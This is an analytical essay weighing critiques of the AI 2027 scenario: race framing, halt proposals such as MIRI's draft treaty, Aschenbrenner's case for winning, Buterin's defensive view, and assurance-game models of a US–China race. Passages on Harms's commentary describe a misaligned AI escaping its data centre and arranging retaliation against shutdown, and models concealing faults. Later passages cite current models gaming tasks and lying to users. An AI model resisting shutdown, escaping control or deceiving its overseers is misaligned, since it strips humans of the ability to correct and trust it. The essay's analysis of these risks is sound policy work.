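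The AI Futures Project has made two small bets that it would probably lose if its warning worked. In its response to critics after publication, it announced a bet with Jan Kulveit, who doubts that *AI 2027* will prove as accurate as Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. The team receives $800 if *AI 2027* has proved as accurate by April 2028 and pays $100 if it hasn't, so it needs only about an 11% chance of winning to break even. In a second bet, it wins $100 if AI reaches the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028 and loses $100 if not. If governments read the scenario and stop the race in time, the team will probably owe $200, an outcome it would presumably welcome.

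However, a missed date would not prove that the warning had worked. When Kokotajlo first moved his dates back, the Irish Examiner explained that AI would take longer than he had expected to learn to code autonomously, which has nothing to do with anyone's restraint. Crediting the warning would require finding a decision that someone made differently because of it.

A conditional forecast avoids some of this trouble. "If no government intervenes, the companies will lose control of their AI" remains a reasonable claim even if governments read it and intervene. Readers also learn from it what could change the outcome. But once a government has intervened, nobody can check what would have happened otherwise, and the authors wanted predictions that people could score.

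*AI 2027* mostly describes events in the present tense rather than conditionally, and its main conditional part is the fork in October 2027. It also predicts government inaction. Kokotajlo told Sun that in an earlier draft, SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, became law. When the real bill failed, the team changed the story to one with essentially no meaningful regulation, which he described as "reading the tea leaves". The project made its forecasts explicitly conditional on government inaction only in August 2026.

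A conditional forecast would show a congressional aide that the outcome depends on what Congress does. *AI 2027* instead predicts that Congress won't do anything that matters, which weakens the case that the scenario warns. The authors certainly don't want the aide to believe that this is settled. When Sun asked about the biggest misunderstanding of the format, Kokotajlo said that people sometimes mistake a best guess for a statement of what will happen, although he thought most readers didn't. A few more conditional statements would have helped the readers who did.

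### A warning with a poor exit

*AI 2027* describes only one way out in any detail, the slowdown ending. A warning is of limited use to people who can't see what to do about it. This objection is harder for the authors to answer than any doubt about their motives, and it resembles the criticism from Saffron Huang and others that the scenario makes doom seem inevitable.

Even some of the scenario's admirers don't believe in the slowdown ending. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Harms says he has been telling lots of people to read the scenario. He also calls the race ending the only realistic path in it and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". According to the AI Futures Project, the researcher Wei Dai asked Kokotajlo why Agent-4 would let humans lock its shared memory without fighting back. Kokotajlo suggested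 several possible reasons but conceded that if Agent-4 could have talked its way out, readers might treat this as an objection to the plausibility of the slowdown ending.

In an online question session soon after publication, one reader asked what it would take for the team to call publicly for a pause. The reader said that most people they knew who had taken *AI 2027* seriously had reacted with despair and felt that nothing could be done. One reader's acquaintances are very weak evidence of how a million visitors reacted, but despair is what one would expect from a frightening story without a believable way out.

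The scenario was built from the most likely events, which made it hard to include ways out of the race. A writer using the name Yitzi published a rival scenario in which a stock market crash, conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay superintelligence into the next decade. The AI Futures Project replied that if each such shock had a 30% chance, the story would leave out every one of them, even though at least one would probably happen. With three independent shocks, the chance of at least one is about 66%. By the same reasoning, the story would leave out a US–China treaty with a 30% chance of success, even though such a treaty would be well worth working for.

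The team found one possible way out of the race in its wargames. Kokotajlo told Sun about a game in which advanced AI produced working lie detectors. The two governments could then question each other's leaders every day about whether anyone was breaking the treaty, which made a treaty far more credible. The same invention also led to a coup and a countercoup, after the President used it to test people's loyalty. *AI 2027* itself gives lie detection one paragraph in an expandable box on verification, and says politicians don't want it because it would harm their ability to lie.

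The authors reply that *AI 2027* was never meant to contain their advice. At the branch point, they promised recommendations and linked to an op-ed as a preview. A few weeks after publication, the project wrote only that it "may also start working on some policy recommendations". When Kokotajlo later spoke to Sun, he described a "policy playbook" with its own scenario, and two new branches that would leave the main story before October 2027. The recommendations eventually appeared as *AI 2040: Plan A*.

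The authors were honest to keep their forecast separate from their policy preferences. If they had changed the forecast to suit a policy they liked, footnote 4 would have been false. Kokotajlo can also fairly say that hardly anyone else had done better. He told Sun that the slowdown ending was, ironically, the most comprehensive positive vision of the AI future, because so few people had written one in detail.

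But he could have published the forecast and the advice separately on the same day. The website's early visitors found a detailed account of how the race kills everyone but had to wait fifteen months for the advice, and many probably never came back.

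## The case that the scenario normalizes racing

Saffron Huang objects to *AI 2027*'s stated aim of predicting the future accurately. Shortly after the scenario came out, she posted that trying to predict AI outcomes in this way is "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". Huang studies the societal impacts of AI at Anthropic, one of the companies in the race. She expands on the post in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast conversation from Reboot.

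Huang's argument is mainly about readers who haven't thought much about AI. They see a team that emphasizes its forecasting credentials and tells a smooth story in which each event leads to the next. Huang thinks they will conclude that the events are "basically inevitable", because the authors' hope that the story won't come true is in a footnote inside an information box. She asks why the authors don't point out where people could change this future if they want to avoid it. She would rather people saw the future as something they build. She also mentions a friend in AI safety who came away from the scenario discouraged.

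Kokotajlo answered Huang online. By her account, he said the team didn't want a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to have that much influence. He also said policy advice would make more sense to people once they understood where things were heading by default. Huang thinks he underrates his influence, and she has a point, since the US Vice President has apparently read his work.

### The investor pitch

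SE Gyges, the critic who told S.K. that Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI proved little, also thinks *AI 2027* is essentially OpenAI's pitch to investors with a warning attached. When Gyges was writing in August 2025, OpenAI was trying to raise $40 billion and expected to lose about $8 billion that year. It needed investors to believe that AI would soon automate research and that the leading company would collect enormous profits. Both happen at OpenBrain in *AI 2027*. In the slowdown ending, the government also shuts down the projects of OpenBrain's American rivals and sells OpenBrain most of their compute.

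Gyges suspects that the information around Kokotajlo at OpenAI shaped the scenario, and doesn't think the company paid anyone to write it. A company naturally rewards people who find reasons why its technology is valuable and spends less effort looking for reasons why it isn't, so a sincere employee can leave with a skewed picture. In *ai 2027 response followup*, Gyges narrows the charge, acknowledging that plenty of people have written about AI that improves itself and that Kokotajlo knew the idea long before he joined OpenAI. Gyges considers the scenario "effectively" propaganda because it assumes one very specific technical and commercial route to such an AI.

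This is a weak explanation of where the scenario came from. Four of the five authors never worked at OpenAI, and Kokotajlo wrote his 2021 forecast before he joined. One LessWrong commenter remembers him expressing broadly similar views back then. The scenario is also unlike a typical investor pitch because in one branch the AI kills people, including the investors. Gyges also isn't always a careful reader, and mistook OpenBrain's 50% gain in research speed for a lead over its competitors until S.K. pointed out the error.

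Gyges has a stronger argument about the point of view. A reader commenting on *agi probably not 2027* objects that OpenBrain isn't simply an alias for OpenAI, but admits that casual readers could easily take it for one. The story does follow the leading American company, and its American rivals matter very little. The AI Futures Project dropped the single-leader assumption in its 2026 follow-up. Someone who follows the leading company through a long story will tend to see every delay as a threat to its lead. Gyges rejects this view altogether: "Taking an arms race as a given is choosing to lose."

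### An older worry about race talk

Academics were worrying about the language of an AI race seven years before *AI 2027*. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) noted that more and more people were describing AI development as a race for strategic advantage. They thought the description had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. They set out to assess the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, and to suggest ways of framing AI that would encourage collaboration.

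In their abstract, they give two examples of these risks, cutting corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict, but they don't say whether each comes from talk of a race or from the race itself. The distinction matters here because a website can spread such talk but can't by itself make two governments compete.

Some harms clearly require an actual race, not just use of the word "race". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing would make it much harder for the US and China to cooperate on safety research and would encourage secrecy, which makes public debate harder. Officials might also tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

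Race talk can do damage earlier, by changing which policies people will consider. A minister who has heard for years that AI is a contest may never ask about joint research with the other side. In June, Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) introduced a collection of essays challenging the idea of AI as a zero-sum competition. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors think this framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling and narrow political choices. They are criticizing race talk in general.

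Corner-cutting falls in between. A manager who wrongly believes that a rival is two months behind has the same reason to skip a test as one whose rival really is. So a scenario could lead a company to cut corners without any actual race, but only if someone with authority over the tests believed it and acted on it. Critics of *AI 2027* often leave out this step when they argue that the story leads to the harms of racing.

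### Ordinary, unavoidable or right

People who say that a text "normalizes" racing may mean that it makes racing seem ordinary, which is the narrow sense of the word. Or they may mean that it makes racing seem unavoidable, or that it endorses racing. Any of these could make a race more likely, but a text can do one without the others.

Making a race seem normal, saying that nobody can prevent it, and endorsing it are different things. News reports of road deaths make them seem ordinary, although nobody approves of them and everyone knows that better driving would have prevented many of them. A hurricane forecast describes something nobody can prevent, without approving of it or making it seem routine. A general who begs parliament to join an arms race thinks that racing is right, but he has to beg because parliament might refuse. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is closer to the general's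 speech than to the hurricane forecast, because Aschenbrenner urges America to win, which he wouldn't need to do if he thought the result was settled.

If racing is inevitable, China will race whatever the United States does. This belief is dangerous because it can persuade even people who hate the idea of a race that the United States may as well try to be in front, since most of the danger is coming anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the premise. It argues that no country is guaranteed to race, and that a country's opponents are much less likely to race if it holds back. The paper also argued, in July 2025, that there was not yet a race to AGI, which would be a reason to doubt that racing is inevitable. Its evidence was that governments were investing relatively little in cutting-edge AI, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and anyone could download many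 of the best models.

The rivalry between the US and China looks unavoidable in *AI 2027*, since it continues in both endings. But the scenario presents human extinction as avoidable, because a single vote prevents it. It also doesn't endorse racing, since its authors say they hope to be wrong.

*AI 2027* also makes racing look ordinary. Almost every powerful character treats it as the sensible course, for reasons that sound like normal official caution about falling behind. S.K. quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the scenario depicts an incompetent government captured by corporate lobbyists. Many readers wouldn't guess this, because the scenario describes the government's decisions in the same even tone as its chip counts. Readers who already think governments are foolish will see foolishness in those decisions, but someone who works for a government may just see how such decisions get made.

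### Precision that looks like certainty

*AI 2027* gives many precise numbers that nobody could know, from OpenBrain's disapproval rating to the share of a model that spies copy from each server. Huang thinks such numbers, combined with the authors' credentials, lead readers to mistake guesses for findings.

The authors did state their uncertainty in a folded box just before the January 2027 chapter, where they call the pace of that year roughly their median guess and say that events could plausibly move up to about five times faster or slower. In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks during 2027. At a fifth of that speed, this would take until the end of 2031, and at five times that speed it would be finished by mid-March 2027.

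Huang knows the margins are wide, and this is partly what annoys her. She complains that honest error bars would fill the entire chart, and asks why the team would then anchor people to one line. The obvious reply is that a story needs a date, but a dated story is also much less probable than it feels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plot has ten steps and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened. The whole plot then has about an 11% chance, but a reader who found each step reasonable could easily finish it thinking the ending was likely.

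Huang's host added that if a specific prediction failed, the authors would probably say that the general trend still held. This was about half right. The AI Futures Project later summed up its record with a single figure for how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario, which measures the general trend. But it also marked its chapter on China's awakening as a miss, so it was not explaining away every failure.

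Huang calls the impression of inevitability an "intended illusion", but I think "intended" is wrong. A team that wanted to look certain would not publish a fivefold margin of error or pay people to write competing scenarios. The rest of the complaint holds up fairly well, because readers easily notice the credentials but have to open a box to find the margin of error. A line giving the range at the top of each 2027 chapter would have done the story little harm.

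### Two endings and no third

Huang says the endings reduce the future to two extremes, with a couple of committee members deciding between them. She finds this a bleak message for anyone not on the committee. The critics worry that readers will focus on choosing between the two endings and stop looking for a third.

The authors can answer that they asked for more endings. Alexander hoped that "people will say no, that's totally wrong, and write their own thing". Lunt quotes this remark in *My AI Predictions for 2027* and responds with a separate set of predictions. Lunt thought the scenario was way off and imagined gloating about it at Christmas 2027, but realised that this wouldn't count without a public prediction. Yitzi's scenario and the prize entries show that other readers also felt free to disagree.

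But people who write their own scenarios are the readers least likely to get stuck on someone else's. The worry is about readers like a congressional aide with one afternoon to spend on the subject. Neither Huang nor Gyges offers evidence about such readers, since Huang's discouraged friend already worked in AI safety. Researchers could test the worry fairly easily by asking two groups to list ways the US–China rivalry over AI might end, after having only one group read *AI 2027*. If that group produced shorter lists, or mostly repeated the scenario's two endings, the critics would have a much better case.

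There are many other options. When S.K. asked what a major disagreement with OpenAI would look like, Gyges suggested prohibiting arms contracts, nationalising the companies, developing AI through an international consortium, or not building it at all. An aide choosing between the two endings of *AI 2027* would find few of these options, partly because the endings split so late.

Huang points out that a player in the wargames behind *AI 2027* makes a decision and immediately sees its effect, whereas a reader of the scenario sees only the finished chain of events. Her host suggests a version that readers could explore by changing the decisions. The team's wargames presumably provided some of the material for this, but building it would have taken much more work than writing two endings.

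The critics are therefore right that the story leaves out a third path, but their claim about its effect on readers is a guess. The guess seems reasonable to me about busy readers, but poor about people who already follow the subject.

### China as thief and rival

Gyges points out that the Chinese AI in *AI 2027* is always misaligned and that only the American one ever turns out well. This makes keeping AI safe and beating China the same goal, which gives readers who care about safety a reason to race.

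This describes the plot accurately. S.K. answers that DeepCent's model is misaligned because the company has less compute and won't take the time to fix the problem, not because it is Chinese. OpenBrain makes the same mistake in the race ending. If China had slowed down while the United States raced, S.K. argues, the American AI would have caused the disaster. The reply works logically, but the authors didn't write that version, so readers would have to work out for themselves that the countries could be swapped.

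The better reply is that China keeps asking for restraint, both before the story splits and in each ending. Readers who counted only the peace offers would have to conclude that the United States was the bigger obstacle to a deal.

China's overtures probably won't count for much with readers, though, because the scenario gives them less space than China's hostile acts. It describes how China steals Agent-2 and how long the theft takes, but gives the August overtures only half a sentence. China also tends to make its offers when it is losing, so a suspicious reader can dismiss them as stalling. Huang's host describes this habit in national security circles. Once analysts assume that a country is an adversary that wants to escalate, they interpret everything it does that way and respond in ways that do cause escalation. She thinks something like this happened early in the Cold War.

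Leaving out the theft wouldn't have helped. If the authors thought Chinese spies would probably steal a model, they had to say so, and people in charge of security at AI companies need to hear it. The authors could instead have given the negotiations their own scene, in which an American official explains why he is turning down a named proposal.

The critics concentrate on American readers and mostly overlook what a Chinese official would learn from *AI 2027*. In the ending meant to be the good one, the White House knowingly lets Beijing sign a decoy treaty, and a coup follows. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that an American offer of a deal might be a trap. So the scenario does support distrust, but on both sides, and Chinese distrust may be the bigger problem for anyone who wants a verified deal.

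### A short pause, then victory

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has to pause for only a few months before the United States races on and wins. Gyges considers this an absurdly small demand of a company building something that could kill everyone. On this reading, the safe route is to do AI research only slightly slower than the pace that causes extinction.

Huang notes that the good outcome involves very little coordination. The authors describe it as muddling through with luck, rude awakenings and "virtuous people winning power struggles", among other things. She contrasts this with climate policy, where the whole discussion is about how to get everyone to cut emissions together. The humans in the slowdown ending never manage that kind of coordination.

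The authors' reply is that they labeled the slowdown ending as not a recommendation. The label addresses the accusation of endorsement, but it doesn't correct the impression that this approach works, because the story still shows it succeeding.

The American President turns down a compromise with China in both endings. Everyone dies in the race ending, but he wins in the slowdown ending because by then OpenBrain has an aligned AI. So the scenario strongly warns against racing with a misaligned AI, but warns only weakly, if at all, against racing with one that you believe to be safe. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that most people at the AI companies don't expect their models to be misaligned.

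*AI 2027* says in an appendix that the pause succeeds only through luck, and anyone who reads the appendix should find the slowdown ending a frightening plan. But the story still shows the pause succeeding. People at AI companies who already want something like this ending are very unlikely to have got the idea from *AI 2027*, but it gives them a detailed version in which everything turns out fine.

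This part of the critics' case holds up best because the reply to it addresses a different accusation. A hawkish official could read the slowdown ending correctly and still decide that the United States should run a proper safety check and then beat China. Huang and Gyges therefore don't need to show that the authors approve of the ending or that anyone misread it.

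## Readers who drew opposite lessons: halt development, or win the race

Two readers can accept most of *AI 2027* and still want opposite policies. They may agree that AI will speed up AI research, that superintelligence could arrive within years, and that the United States and China could end up competing for it. One concludes that governments should stop everyone from building it, and the other that America should build it first, by as wide a margin as possible. The first can cite the ending in which everybody loses the race, and the second can cite the one in which America wins.

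Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, find the same split among experts. Some hold what they call the dominance doctrine, that whoever builds superintelligence first will overpower everyone else. Others hold the extinction doctrine, that humanity will lose control of it and probably die out. The two groups largely agree on how fast and how far AI will advance, but disagree about whether the people running a superintelligence could keep it under control.

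### Why a halt advocate likes the scenario

In a commentary for MIRI, Max Harms praises *AI 2027* but says its slowdown ending needs miracles. His main worry is coordination. He thinks a country that went back to an older model, as America does in that ending, would soon fall behind a rival that didn't. If both countries paused, he expects that people who wanted to go faster would take the models abroad and continue there. He also expects both governments to cheat. To him, only a global moratorium seems likely to work, and he considers that extremely hard to get.

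He also doubts that the people or the AI would behave as the slowdown ending requires. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping are used to leading humans, so he expects them to ask for better oversight of a misaligned AI when they need a fundamentally different kind of mind. Harms thinks Agent-4 should see the shutdown coming, because by 2027 it will have read *AI 2027*. He expects it to escape its data centre as a precaution and set up some retaliation in case anyone switches it off. He also worries about OpenBrain's repair work, because developers who keep selecting models that seem safe may end up with models that are good at hiding their faults.

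He expects a closer race than the one in the scenario. He sees the leading American companies as nearly level with each other, and wouldn't be surprised if China had caught up or taken the lead by August 2027, with better algorithms making up for fewer chips. That would make it even harder for one company to pause.

Harms nonetheless sees great value in delay. He says nobody associated with *AI 2027* puts the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 95%, and he thinks humanity would probably be safe if it reached 2050 without handing the planet over to AI. One old argument against delay was that alignment researchers had to see advanced systems before they could make progress. Harms thinks this no longer holds, because researchers now do useful work on existing models.

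In response to the charge that such scenarios are self-fulfilling, he agrees that it is "very important to not assume that we must race", but says that forecasters should tell the truth, and the race ending looks far truer to him than the other one. He adds that people could still abandon racing if there were common knowledge of why it is a bad strategy, and that documents like *AI 2027* help to create it. Common knowledge is a demanding condition, because Washington and Beijing must each see the danger and also know that the other sees it.

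### The halt as a treaty

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* shows what a halt might involve. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency to carry it out. The drafters say they are not policymakers or experts in international law, and that their numbers are guesses.

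| Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | No run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations; agency approval between 10²² and 10²⁴; no oversight below that |
| Further training of an existing model | No run above 10²³ operations |
| Chips | Within 120 days, owners move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to a monitored site |
| Research | No work on better frontier training methods or more efficient AI chips, unless the agency allows it under monitoring |
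| Inspections | A majority of a 15-member council can order one, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours |
| Enforcement | Sanctions first; as a last resort, sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes |
| Leaving | Twelve months' notice, during which the country gives up or disables its large clusters and chip-making equipment |

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team later developed the proposal further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed training limit. People could go on using models like it, but nobody could train another on that scale. The team prefers a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

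The research ban is probably the hardest part to accept, and Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They defend the ban on the grounds that better algorithms have, in the past, cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If inspectors ignore clusters of up to 16 H100s, then after three years at that rate, about 0.6 of an H100 (16/27) could do what a 16-chip cluster did at the start. Inspectors would then have to track single chips, and eventually home computers.

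The draft also gives individual governments considerable freedom to use force. Any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project may attack it as a last resort, even in a country that never signed. The council reviews the attack but can't undo one that was based on bad intelligence. Some officials in *AI 2027* see a treaty and bombing as alternatives, but this draft combines them, with bombing as the way to enforce the other terms, so a halt isn't simply the peaceful option.

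Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, everyone would forgo some useful AI, and governments could abuse the monitoring, although the team thinks the current path carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. The halt could last decades, because it would continue until conditions were safe enough, perhaps after the alignment field had spent years successfully solving problems. The team concedes that the political will for any of this doesn't yet exist, so it suggests starting with confidence-building and transparency measures.

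China's participation is essential. The team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The team would therefore begin with a governing council of only the United States and China, while the earlier draft gives seats to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Kokotajlo and Larsen commented on the paper without necessarily endorsing it, and their own *AI 2040: Plan A* also centres on a US–China deal.

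A treaty like this would be at least as unlikely politically as anything in the slowdown ending. But it wouldn't depend on an unlikely technical success, because alignment researchers could fail for twenty years and try again instead of having to succeed within a few months.

### Winning in order to be careful

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on China, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could decide a war. He compares this lead to the one an American-led coalition had in the Gulf War, when its weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 292 people and killed tens of thousands. He thinks the leading country could even destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy used them.

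Aschenbrenner doesn't take an American lead for granted. He says China can already make adequate chips and that in the previous decade it added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He considers algorithms its weakness, but thinks American companies guard theirs so badly that Chinese spies could steal them. He therefore wants the companies to secure their secrets, build their data centres in America and work with the military and intelligence agencies. According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he also proposes that the government take over the leading labs. Later in 2024, a congressional commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project.

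Situational Awareness argues that "the United States must win," but it also warns against a close race. With a two-month lead, America would have no margin for safety and would rush through the most dangerous period. With a two-year lead, it could "cash in" part of that lead by stopping for six months to check its systems, or by moving a large share of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. On this view, the United States can be careful only if it is well ahead of China.

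Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an early safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that by the time both governments took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it, they would also realise that being a few months behind could mean being behind for good. In a footnote, he compares a ban on superintelligence to complete nuclear disarmament, which he thinks would be unstable because the first country to cheat would gain an enormous advantage. By contrast, the nuclear agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so cheating by building a few more gained little. He would wait until America was clearly going to win, then offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules.

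America's lead is six or seven months, so it would have to more than triple that lead to reach two years, which means racing harder now in order to be careful later. *AI 2027* is less demanding. In it, OpenBrain pauses with a lead of only two months and succeeds, though by Aschenbrenner's standard the attempt should have been hopeless.

It is also doubtful that a government with a lead would use it to slow down. The American leaders in *AI 2027* are reluctant to do so however large their lead is. The atomic bomb project is a real precedent. The United States began it partly out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first, and continued after learning that Germany was nowhere near having one.

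Critics accuse Aschenbrenner of promoting the race. They say he presents superintelligence mainly as something China might use against America rather than as a threat to everyone, and that governments tend to respond to threats from rivals with secrecy and haste. According to Lawfare, he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on the same thesis. That financial interest is a reason to check his claims carefully, though it also suggests that he believed them.

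The accusation is true of Aschenbrenner in a way that it isn't of *AI 2027*, because he openly tells America to win. Whether he is wrong to do so depends on how dangerous his plan is. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's technical governance team examined a US national project based partly on his story. It rated the risks of losing control of AI, of war and of a lasting bad regime as high, and the risk of misuse as low. Under a halt, it rated all of these risks as low except that of a lasting bad regime, which it rated as medium. These ratings are the judgments of people who already favoured a halt, so they are more useful for understanding the team's position than for proving it.

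Aschenbrenner's best reply is that a race is coming whatever he writes. He expects China's leaders to notice once AI revenue soars and machines begin to automate software engineering. He admits he doesn't know their intentions, but thinks America should assume they will make an all-out effort. He could add that a government that can't get a treaty still has to decide how to protect its models from theft. The MIRI team agrees that models need protection, because every stolen copy gives another group the means to race.

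### Buterin and the chance of defence

Vitalik Buterin questions the assumption, common among both halters and racers, that nobody could resist an AI once it was far enough ahead. His objection in *My response to AI 2027* begins with the biological attack in the race ending. An airborne disease spreads as long as each infected person passes it to more than one other on average. Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, rapid testing threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. That would be about enough to stop measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, which each infected person passes to roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity.

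An engineered disease could be worse than measles, and Buterin doesn't claim that people would be safe, only that an AI in a comfortable position might not risk an attack that could partly fail. For such defences to work, he says, local authorities must run them independently of the leading AI, that AI must be unable to hack them all at once, and it must not control what people read and hear so thoroughly that nobody bothers to defend themselves. He is fairly hopeful about preventing hacking, because developers with good AI tools could find the flaws in their software before releasing it. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have their own AIs that check what they are told.

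Buterin's policies overlap only partly with either camp's. Like the halt advocates, he wants to slow superintelligence down, and he would rather it came in 30 years than in 10. He suggests a treaty regulating the most advanced hardware, with no exemption for armed forces, which he considers the main source of danger. But he also wants AI to spread widely, including through open models, so that nobody gets far ahead of everyone else. He would put more effort into making the world harder to attack and less into hunting for attackers. He sees much of the danger in the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner regards as a safety margin. Helping an American company beat China increases the risk, he argues, because it removes the rivals who could resist if the winner's AI turned out to be misaligned.

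Scher and colleagues doubt that defensive technology would be enough, though they don't answer Buterin by name. Some weapons may always be cheaper to use than to stop. Even where defenders have the advantage in the long run, attackers could get the new tools first.

Buterin expects the world's second-strongest AI to help install the sensors and filters that protect people, but in the race ending of *AI 2027* that AI, DeepCent-2, sides with Agent-5 against humanity. Rival AIs protect people only if at least one of them is on people's side, so his proposal also depends on someone solving the control problem, though perhaps not for the most powerful system.

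Buterin's approach also works better if progress is fairly steady. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained that if every AI grows exponentially, one that is twice as powerful as its rival stays twice as powerful. If growth is faster than exponential, the leader pulls away, and a single sudden breakthrough might let its discoverer take over. The research multiplier in *AI 2027* keeps rising, and that kind of growth turns a small lead into a large one. Buterin acknowledges that his arguments are more convincing if superintelligence takes longer to arrive.

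### Can anyone win?

The value of being first depends on whether the winner can control what it has built. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a national effort would raise America's chance of reaching superintelligence first from 50% to 90%. If there is a 90% chance that the first superintelligence obeys its makers, the effort raises the chance that America both gets there first and stays in control from 45% to 81%. If the chance of obedience is only 10%, the effort raises it from 5% to 9%, and there is a 90% chance that whoever gets there first loses along with everyone else.

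Aschenbrenner would object that the chance of obedience isn't fixed, because a longer lead leaves more time to work on it. This good objection shows that the two camps are closer than they seem. In the chapter summaries that Bmann Consulting reposted as *Situational Awareness*, he calls control of superhuman AI an unsolved but "solvable problem". Scher and colleagues also allow for building superintelligence eventually, once it is safe. They mainly disagree with him about how long the solution will take. He thinks an extra six months at the critical moment, taken from a two-year lead, could make the difference, while they think even a five-year pause might be too short.

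If alignment takes one more year of careful work, a big lead over China is worth having and somebody could win the race. If it takes twenty years, no country could get far enough ahead to do the work alone, so every country that raced would lose, and only an agreement could provide enough time.

Nobody knows whether the safety problem will take months or decades to solve, but the evidence so far casts doubt on months. Scher and colleagues point to current models that exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. Dubach likewise thinks research on deceptive behaviour in AI has weakened the case for Aschenbrenner's optimism about safety. This doesn't show that the problem will take decades, since developers might find a better method next year. But nobody has offered enough evidence to justify a plan that depends on solving it during a short pause.

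Aschenbrenner's case against a treaty also depends on control, because cheating brings a decisive advantage only if the cheating government can control the superintelligence it builds. If it can't, a secret project is suicidal, and a government that understood this would have no reason to start one. But a government may be tempted if it merely believes it can control a superintelligence, as China's leaders do out of wishful thinking in the slowdown ending. The prospects for a halt therefore depend on what Washington and Beijing each believe about control, and on what each thinks the other believes.

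## Whether expecting a race creates one, and whether China was already racing

Two governments that would both rather avoid a race can still end up in one if each expects the other to start one. A forecast of a race could therefore help cause it, as critics of *AI 2027* fear. This risk depends on what each country thinks it would gain by racing and on whether the race had already begun when the scenario came out.

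### When a forecast can start a race

Suppose the United States and China each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race to superintelligence or slow down. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 4, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. These payoffs and the variations below are invented.

Let *q* be one country's estimate of the chance that the other will race. Slowing down is then worth 4(1 − *q*) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 3 − 2*q*. Racing is worth more once *q* is above one half. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to do what it expects the other to do.

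Slowing down has the higher expected payoff when *q* is 40% (2.4 versus 2.2), but racing does when *q* is 60% (1.8 versus 1.6). A story that raised both governments' *q* from 40% to 60% would therefore start a race that neither wanted, and each would get 1 instead of 4. The race would also make the story's authors look like good forecasters.

This changes if the prize for racing while the other country slows down is big enough. Suppose it is 5 instead of 3, because the winner gains lasting dominance, as the race narrative claims. Racing is then worth 5 − 4*q*, one point more than slowing down whatever the value of *q*. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country races whatever it expects the other to do, though both would be better off if neither raced, so a story that makes a race seem more likely does no extra harm. When Kokotajlo told Sun that AI companies would find some other excuse for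 speed if *AI 2027* didn't exist, he was in effect saying that the companies are in this position.

Now suppose that racing leads to disaster because nobody can control the result. If both race, each gets −2. A country that slows down alone also gets −2, since it can't escape what the other one builds. The lone racer has a little more time to be careful and gets 1. Slowing down is worth 4 − 6*q* and racing 1 − 3*q*, so slowing down is better by 3 − 3*q*, which is never negative. (If a lone race were just as deadly for the racer, slowing down would look better still.)

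| Version | Both slow | Both race | Slow alone | Race alone | When racing pays better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | When *q* is above one half |
| Bigger prize | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | Always |
| Disaster | 4 | −2 | −2 | 1 | Never |

The warning effect comes from persuading governments that they are in the disaster version. Its one weak spot is at *q* = 1, where a government is certain its rival will race. Racing and slowing down are then equally bad, so the government neither gains nor loses by slowing down.

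### A story that changes two beliefs

*AI 2027* predicts that the two countries will probably race and that the race will probably kill everyone. The first prediction raises *q*, while the second makes the disaster version more believable, so the scenario pushes the same reader in opposite directions.

Let *d* be the probability a reader gives to the disaster version, with the remaining probability on the assurance game. Racing is then the better choice only if *q* is above (1 + 2*d*)/(2 + *d*). That threshold is 50% for a reader who rules out the disaster version, 67% for one who gives it a 25% chance, and 80% for one who gives it a 50% chance.

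An official might start with *q* at 40% and no belief in the disaster (*d* at 0), and at those values favour slowing down. Suppose reading the scenario raises the official's *q* to 70%. If *d* has risen only to 25%, the official now wants to race. If *d* has risen to 50%, the official still wants to slow down, and has a better reason than before. A reader who shares Buterin's doubts about the biological attack is more likely to end up wanting to race.

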